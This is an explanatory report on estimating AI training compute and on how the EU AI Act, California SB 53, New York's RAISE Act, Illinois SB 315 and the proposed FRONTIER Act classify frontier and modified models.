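| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
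| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion of 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

These estimates cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, broad set of data. GLM-5's total would reach 10^25 FLOP only if Z.ai had used almost half as much computing power on later stages as on pre-training.

### From chips and hours

The second method works from the hardware:

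training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. According to Erben and colleagues, language models typically achieve between 20% and 60%.

Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, equivalent to running 16,384 chips for 78 days. The chips were Nvidia H100s, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40% utilisation, the estimate is (3.084 × 10^7 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 16% more than the parameter method gives, which is good agreement because the two calculations share no inputs.

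The agreement depends on knowing the utilisation. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would give 5.5 × 10^25 here.

Peak speed can also mislead, because it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit format and reported 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Assuming the 8-bit peak and 50% utilisation gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the parameter estimate and just below the EU's upper threshold. The parameter estimate implies that utilisation was actually about 17% of that peak. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but had to guess the rest could easily put V3 in the wrong tier.

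Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the gap was at most a factor of two.

The Commission's own annex seems to contain a much larger gap between the two methods. The hardware method gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for its Model H, which appears to be Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. But Meta's model card lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens, so the parameter method gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The estimates differ by a factor of about ten and fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Perhaps utilisation was far below the assumed 50%. Meta also trained the model partly on the outputs of larger Llama models, and the parameter method omits the computing needed to run them.

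### What to add up

Both methods need a rule for which compute counts towards the model's total. A developer runs experiments, abandons some of them, generates synthetic training data, trains the model in several stages and tests it. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters.

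The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Reinforcement learning clearly counts, since it updates the parameters. The computing used to produce the attempts should count too, because it contributes to the model's capabilities, and it can be the larger part. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

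Synthetic data is more contentious. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computing used for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computing used to generate any data that could be reused to train other models. They compare such data to human-written text, whose production nobody counts, and they don't want to treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting this computing.

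The difference can determine how a model is classified. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens. It then has the model generate 4 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, fine-tunes it on the best tenth, and finishes with reinforcement learning on another trillion tokens of the model's own attempts. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter instead of the six needed for training.

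| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Counts under the Commission's guidelines? | Counts under Erben and colleagues' proposal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 8.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on the tenth it keeps | 0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the attempts | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | 2.00 | No | No |
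| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.10 | No | No |
| Total that counts | | 10.24 | 9.44 |

The model is above the EU's upper threshold by the first count and below it by the second. Pre-training alone, the only part that outsiders can usually estimate, would have left it well below. The developer could also bring the model below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data. The Commission exempts publicly accessible data because it may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet.

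Some of the Commission's other exclusions also favour particular techniques. A company doesn't have to count the training of a large model from which it distils a smaller one, or of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning. If it merges several models into one, however, the training of all of them counts. The rules are simpler for the lower threshold of 10^23, where only computing that directly contributes to parameter updates counts, so synthetic data generation is excluded.

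In California, the total includes the computing power used for pre-training and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. The statutory definition doesn't mention synthetic data or abandoned runs. A developer close to 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself whether to count the computing power used to generate synthetic data. Abandoned runs presumably don't count, because they did not train the model in question.

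These rules mattered less when pre-training took nearly all the computing power. Erben and colleagues estimate that one later stage, fine-tuning on example answers, took about 1% as much computing as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, the stages after pre-training took about 20% of the total. Erben and colleagues also propose that developers need not track minor techniques in detail if together they use less than 20% of the total. That looks too generous near a threshold, because a developer that reported 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP under this allowance could have used almost 10.5 × 10^24.

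### When to estimate, and how accurately

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before the main pre-training run begins, because by then they have planned the run and allocated the chips. If the estimate reaches the upper threshold, the provider must notify the Commission promptly, within two weeks at most. If it doesn't, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, since its own later fine-tuning can push the total over the threshold.

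The notification must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it. The second digit implies more precision than the method provides, since the Commission allows a 30% error. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 has no duty to notify on that basis, even though the true figure might be 1.2 × 10^25.

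The best moment to notify is a compromise between certainty and warning time. Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer learns more about its final total, from planning the data centre (up to a year before training) to the end of the run. They prefer the point when the developer commits its chips to the final run. By then it has tested its design on a small scale and can predict the total with confidence, but it has not yet spent most of the money. The study is inconsistent about how long before training this happens, giving days to two weeks in one passage, one to three weeks in another, and three to four weeks in a third.

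At that stage regulators learn that a large model is coming but little about what it will be able to do. A provider arguing that its model doesn't belong in the upper tier has to rely on forecasts and comparisons with existing models. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend a second, fuller report when training ends and a third when the model is final. They also warn that the scheme depends on a training run having a beginning. If a company updates one model continuously, the model's total training compute gradually rises and there is no obvious day to notify regulators.

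### Checking the developer's figure

Regulators mostly have to rely on the total that the developer reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure or detect a training run the developer had left out.

Erben and colleagues would start by requiring both estimates and averaging them, whereas the Commission's guidelines require only one method. The main text of the study uses the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean, but for Llama 3.1 405B both come to 4.1 × 10^25. Comparing the two estimates is more useful than averaging them. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. The gap for Model H is almost that large, and nothing suggests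 that Meta misreported its figures, so a large gap seems a better reason to question a developer than to accuse it. A developer could also evade the check by understating the chip-hours and the tokens by the same proportion.

An independent check needs information from someone other than the developer. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. These records would give an upper limit on a training run's compute, unless the customer split the work among several cloud companies or owned its own data centre. Erben and colleagues also consider mapping large computing clusters, tracking electricity use and protecting whistleblowers. Another idea is to investigate models whose benchmark scores seem too high for their reported compute. That might catch some false reports, but it would also flag developers that had found more efficient ways to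 train. The legal obstacle is that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation from the companies.

Technical monitoring could eventually help. Software can already recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests that Ansari cites, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. H100 chips contain counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are not secure against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

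### Which models have passed 10^26

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter or token counts for their leading models, so outside analysts infer them from hardware purchases, prices, speed and performance.

Published accounts disagree on whether California's SB 53 covered any existing model. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, written after the governor signed the law in September 2025, states that no current foundation model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts thought a few models had already passed the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major companies would probably follow soon.

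The published numbers rule out the reason Brookings gives. Llama 3.1 405B came within a factor of three of the threshold in July 2024, more than a year before the law. That month, according to Erben and colleagues, xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations, the threshold, in 29 days, and large training runs usually last two to four months. This does not prove that xAI used the whole cluster for one model, but the cluster was large enough to reach the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was about 5 × 10^26, five times the threshold. The largest gap that Erben and colleagues report between the two methods is a factor of two, and an error of that size would still leave Grok 4 well above the threshold.

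## Deciding whether a model falls under a frontier AI law

Once a developer has estimated its model's training compute, it can check the figure against the laws on the most capable models. Two are in force as of December 2026: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set a national test.

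| Law | Compute test | Other tests | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or designation by the Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
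| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties in two steps, set by revenue and spending on AI | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |

These tests apply only to models that are general-purpose under the EU's definition or foundation models under the American one. A weather model would fall outside all five, even if it were trained with 10^27 FLOP.

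### The EU's upper tier

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide that a model belongs there because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

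The EU AI Act uses training compute only as evidence of a model's capabilities. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. The underlying test compares the model with the most advanced models, as do most definitions of "frontier" outside the statutes. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that the required level of ability will change as capabilities increase, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it. A model can therefore be well above the threshold even though it is well behind the leading models. Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly four times the threshold, must be in that position by now.

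The upper tier's name refers to "systemic risk", which covers a lot. It includes actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread widely and the risk is specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what a provider in this tier must do about it:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
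- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's code of practice or by other adequate means. The duties apply in addition to the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models. The provider must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run.

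Classification makes the most difference to providers of open-source models. Below the upper tier, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. In the upper tier, they lose these exemptions.

### Rebutting the EU's presumption

A provider that reports a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue in the same notification that the model should "exceptionally" stay out of the upper tier. The European Commission's guidelines describe how the Commission will handle such arguments.

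A provider's most natural argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and has to supply what it knows about the model's abilities, including benchmark results. These results may be forecasts, because a notification can be due before training starts. A scaling analysis, for instance, predicts a large model's scores from those of smaller ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

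The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, considering how far the compute exceeds the threshold and any other evidence of the model's ability. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so they would probably fail if the model is only slightly behind the leading models.

A provider can also accept that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it presents no systemic risk. It is hard to see what would make this argument work. The Commission won't exclude a model because of its existing or planned safety measures. It reasons that such a model still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing and reducing. The measures do help the provider meet its duties for models with systemic risk.

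The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition and continue while the Commission considers a provider's arguments against the classification. Before rejecting those arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear the provider's response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

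Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse it. This could happen if the provider's argument relied on modest forecasts and the finished model performs better than expected. The Commission can also designate the model later on other grounds. Failing to notify is worse for the provider, because the Commission can still designate the model and can also fine the provider.

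### California's compute and revenue tests

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. California has no presumption for a developer to rebut. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Intended computing power counts, so a company that begins a training run planned to reach 1.5 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day.

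The law's heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. A start-up that belongs to a big technology group therefore counts as large from the beginning, unlike one in which the group holds a minority stake without control.

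The revenue test is also based on the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue rose from $50 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027 would therefore become a large frontier developer in January 2028, even if its models had not changed.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
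| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

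Developers below the revenue line have light duties. They must publish basic facts, including their website, the model's release date and the languages it supports, only if they make the model available to others. Most companies would publish these facts anyway. A small company that trained a frontier model and kept it in-house would have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but would not otherwise have to disclose anything about the model.

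The most important part of the heavier tier is the safety framework, in which developers explain how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about such risks, and how they protect the model's parameters from theft. The law lets developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities but requires them to follow the framework they publish.

California's definition of "catastrophic risk" is much narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or a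 model that evades control. Discrimination in hiring, for example, could fall within the EU's definition, which refers to fundamental rights, but not within California's.

Under the reporting duty, theft of a frontier model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt as a result.

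SB 53 was narrowed in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the bill was already milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

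### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses California's tests, but the legislature first passed different ones. The original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The governor signed that version in December 2025, having already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

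The amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The new test mattered most for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A start-up with a $200 million training run and little revenue would have met the original test but now falls in the lighter tier.

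The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions of foundation model, frontier model and catastrophic risk almost word for word. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a statement identifying their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

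The penalties apply to fewer companies than the duties. Any frontier developer has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but the main penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers. Another clause penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without having filed a statement. The definitions don't include that term, but the drafters presumably meant a large developer's frontier model.

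The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a late version of the bill, uses the same compute and revenue figures. The final law's definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that has worked out its position in one of the three states has therefore mostly worked it out for the other two.

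Illinois was the first state to require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement begins in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the engrossed text, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

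The revenue threshold matters considerably more in Illinois than in California. In California, a company whose revenue exceeds $500 million has to write a framework and publish more about its risk assessments. In Illinois, it also has to give an outsider access to its unredacted records.

### Federal orders and bills

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold to American policy. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but by then 10^26 had become the usual starting point for state bills.

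Trump signed an order in 2026 that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier AI by federal agencies, Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that June. It is unclear which models count as frontier for these reviews, but this does less harm than it would in a statute, because a company unsure whether its model qualifies can offer it for review or decline without breaking the law.

Another order, of 29 September 2026, told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The administration uses the new name for all AI, which could include a spam filter, so the name doesn't indicate whether a model is at the frontier.

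#### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. In June, they had published a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Mollenkamp reported that the draft ran to 269 pages and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act came out of the same project, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

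The bill defines a foundation model in California's words and uses the same compute threshold for frontier models. It measures the developer differently, by combining revenue with spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, affiliates included:

- A large frontier developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion.
- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

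The federal bill's spending test would bring in companies that rely on investors' money, which a test of revenue alone puts in the lighter tier. It could also exclude some companies that California counts as large, such as a profitable firm with $2 billion in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model but spent only $900 million on AI over three years. The bill's measure is updated every month, so it would also reflect a company's growth sooner than a test based on the previous calendar year.

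Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Theft of a model's parameters would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, unlike in California. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and have an annual audit of whether they had followed it. Very large developers would have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether their precautions, including the framework itself, were adequate and to report at least every six months.

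In every tier, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. For this power, whether a model was above 10^26 operations would matter much more than how much its developer earned.

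The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary from Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets, so the federal tiers would probably replace the state ones if Congress passed the bill in this form. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, so for now American developers have to use the state tests.

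### Three models under European and American law

The differences are easiest to see with invented models. Suppose three companies each offer a general-purpose model in both the EU and California, and none belongs to a larger group.

| Model | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, from a company earning $2 billion a year | Upper tier, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | No duties | No duties |
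| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, from a start-up earning $50 million a year | Upper tier | Lighter duties | Lighter or heavier duties, depending on past revenue and spending |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP, with near-leading ability | General-purpose; upper tier if the Commission designates it | No duties | No duties |

The EU and California differ somewhat in how they treat compute, ability and revenue. California defines a frontier model by a compute threshold alone, so a model's ability doesn't affect whether it qualifies. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and serves only as evidence of ability, so other evidence can bring in a model below it or exclude one above it. The EU does not consider the provider's revenue when classifying a model.

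#### A large company with a mid-sized model

The first company must notify the Commission of its 4 × 10^25 FLOP and take on the upper-tier duties. It has a reasonable case for a rebuttal if its benchmark scores are clearly below those of the leading models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, was about 12 times as much compute, so by late 2026 the company's total is weak evidence that its model is among the best. However, the Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the legal threshold, and a total four times the threshold weakens the company's case. The rebuttal would fail if the model's scores turned out to be close to the leaders'.

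In California, the company's $2 billion in revenue has no effect, because revenue matters only for developers that have passed the compute test. This model would pass the test only if the company added another 6 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, more than it used to train the model originally. If the company trained a separate model with more than 10^26 operations, it would become a large frontier developer, but its safety framework would have to cover only that model.

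#### A start-up with a very large model

Performing 2 × 10^26 operations takes about 140 million chip-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $280 million, more than five times the start-up's annual revenue, so investors must be paying for most of it.

The EU makes no allowance for the start-up's size. The model is at 20 times the threshold, so a rebuttal looks hopeless unless the training went badly wrong. The start-up would have to do the same kinds of evaluation, risk assessment and security work as a company a hundred times its size.

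In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it doesn't need a safety framework or a published risk assessment. The original RAISE Act would have treated it differently, because its computing costs are well over $100 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer if it had spent $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. A start-up training models of this size could well spend $1 billion within a few runs.

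#### An efficient model near the top

The third company's model was trained with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, or three tenths of the EU's upper threshold. Its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP, so the ordinary duties for general-purpose models apply, but the Act does not presume that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, and would have good reason to if its abilities were close to those of the leading models. If the company had released the model under a free licence, designation would also end the exemptions that come with that licence.

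Under the European rules, a model belongs to the upper tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, and the Commission's guidelines treat being "amongst" the most advanced models as sufficient. Under the same guidelines, though, only compute currently triggers the duty to notify, through the 10^25 threshold or a similar one for modified models. Read literally, the two rules could place a model trained with less compute in the upper tier without obliging its provider to tell anyone. In practice, the provider would probably wait for the Commission to act, and the Commission would first have to notice the model.

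California has no equivalent of designation, so the model stays outside SB 53 however capable it is. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that foundation models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

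## Deciding when a modified model counts as a new one

These laws are easiest to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish, but most companies adapt a model that somebody else trained. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many EU businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. If every adapted model legally counted as new, a law firm that fine-tuned a language model on its old letters would have to document it as if the firm had built it. But if adapted models never counted as new, a company could retrain a model almost completely, and the original developer would still have the legal duties for a model it had never seen.

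Many adaptations, such as writing better instructions for a model or connecting it to a search engine, change only the system around the model. A company that makes such changes can still acquire duties under other parts of the AI Act. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for a low-risk use being repurposed for a high-risk one. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes that do affect a model's behaviour, including fine-tuning, pruning (deleting parameters), quantisation (storing parameters with less precision) and unlearning (removing information from the model).

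### The EU's one-third rule

Recital 97 of the AI Act mentions that companies may fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act does not specify when a company that does so becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the answer depends first on who made the change. If the original provider changes a model after the main pre-training run starts, or has someone else do so on its behalf, it is still the same model, however large the change. Only another company can become a provider by modifying the model.

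It can be unclear who has modified a model. For example, a customer can fine-tune a model through the developer's online service, choosing the training data while the developer keeps the parameters. The guidelines suggest that control of the parameters may be an important factor, but leave the question to be decided case by case.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of this is a modification that used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. The European Commission expects a modification of that size to matter to regulators and to companies that build on the model, and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. It also thinks the original provider of an upper-tier model cannot reasonably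 foresee how such a modification would affect systemic risk.

The threshold is relative so that it treats large and small models alike. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters doesn't change how many there are, so the parameter count cancels out of the compute formula. The modifier therefore crosses the threshold if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

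Some developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace it with a fixed threshold:

- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original model is in the upper tier
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it is not

These figures are usually stricter than the real one-third threshold, because most models are well above the minimum for their tier. For an original model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the upper tier, a third would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 90 times the fallback figure.

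A modifier that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so its new provider must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

### A case on each side of the line

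Suppose an insurer fine-tunes all of Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens of claims files. That takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The threshold is a third of the original training compute, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the insurer has used about a five-hundredth of it. The insurer would have to train on more than 5.2 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. It therefore does not become the provider of a general-purpose model, though it may be the provider of the system it builds.

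Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor launched in March 2026, appears to be well over the threshold for a new model. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes two further phases of training, first more pre-training, mainly on code, and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the pre-training, which would put Cursor's share of the total compute at about three quarters or more.

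If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of the total training compute, Cursor used three times the original's training compute, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, which followed in May, *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, or almost six times the original's compute. According to Moonshot's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), Cursor trained the model on another company's platform, so Moonshot does not seem to have made the changes itself.

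When the original model is outside the upper tier, only compute that directly updates parameters counts toward the threshold, and it is unclear whether that includes compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. The answer probably doesn't matter for Composer 2, which would pass the threshold even if only a little over a ninth of Cursor's compute counted. Cursor would do better to argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose, but that is hard to defend for a model that started out general.

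A company in this position also has to check whether its model falls in the upper tier. The European Commission counts the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds on, so Composer 2's total would be about four times that of Kimi K2.5. That total would pass 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 had used more than 2.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so it would reach that figure with 13 trillion training tokens, fewer than DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5 used. Cursor may therefore have an upper-tier model even if Moonshot does not.

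### What the one-third rule misses

The relative threshold becomes very high for the largest models. A third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could fine-tune a model of that size with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the compute that the AI Act treats as a sign of high-impact capabilities, and still be below this threshold.

Compute is also a poor measure of some of the changes that matter most. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. Safety training is probably also easier to remove than to add. A short round of fine-tuning that made a model willing to help with weapons could greatly change its systemic risk while using a tiny fraction of the original compute.

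It is unclear whether such a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative" and base the test on how significant the change is, which suggests that the modifier could. In its questions and answers, however, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. On that reading, someone who makes a dangerous modification with little compute does not become a provider.

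In July 2025 the Commission accepted that few modifications might meet the criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Composer 2, which came out eight months later, already seems to meet it.

### Judging a model by how its behaviour changed

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change directly. Their study, from the same Joint Research Centre collection as the work on measuring generality, uses the same scores in four cognitive domains. Evaluators would test the original and modified models and add up the absolute differences between their scores in each domain. If a model scored 4.0 in every domain before fine-tuning and 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.9 afterwards, the total difference would be 1.2. The modified model would count as new if the total exceeded some threshold.

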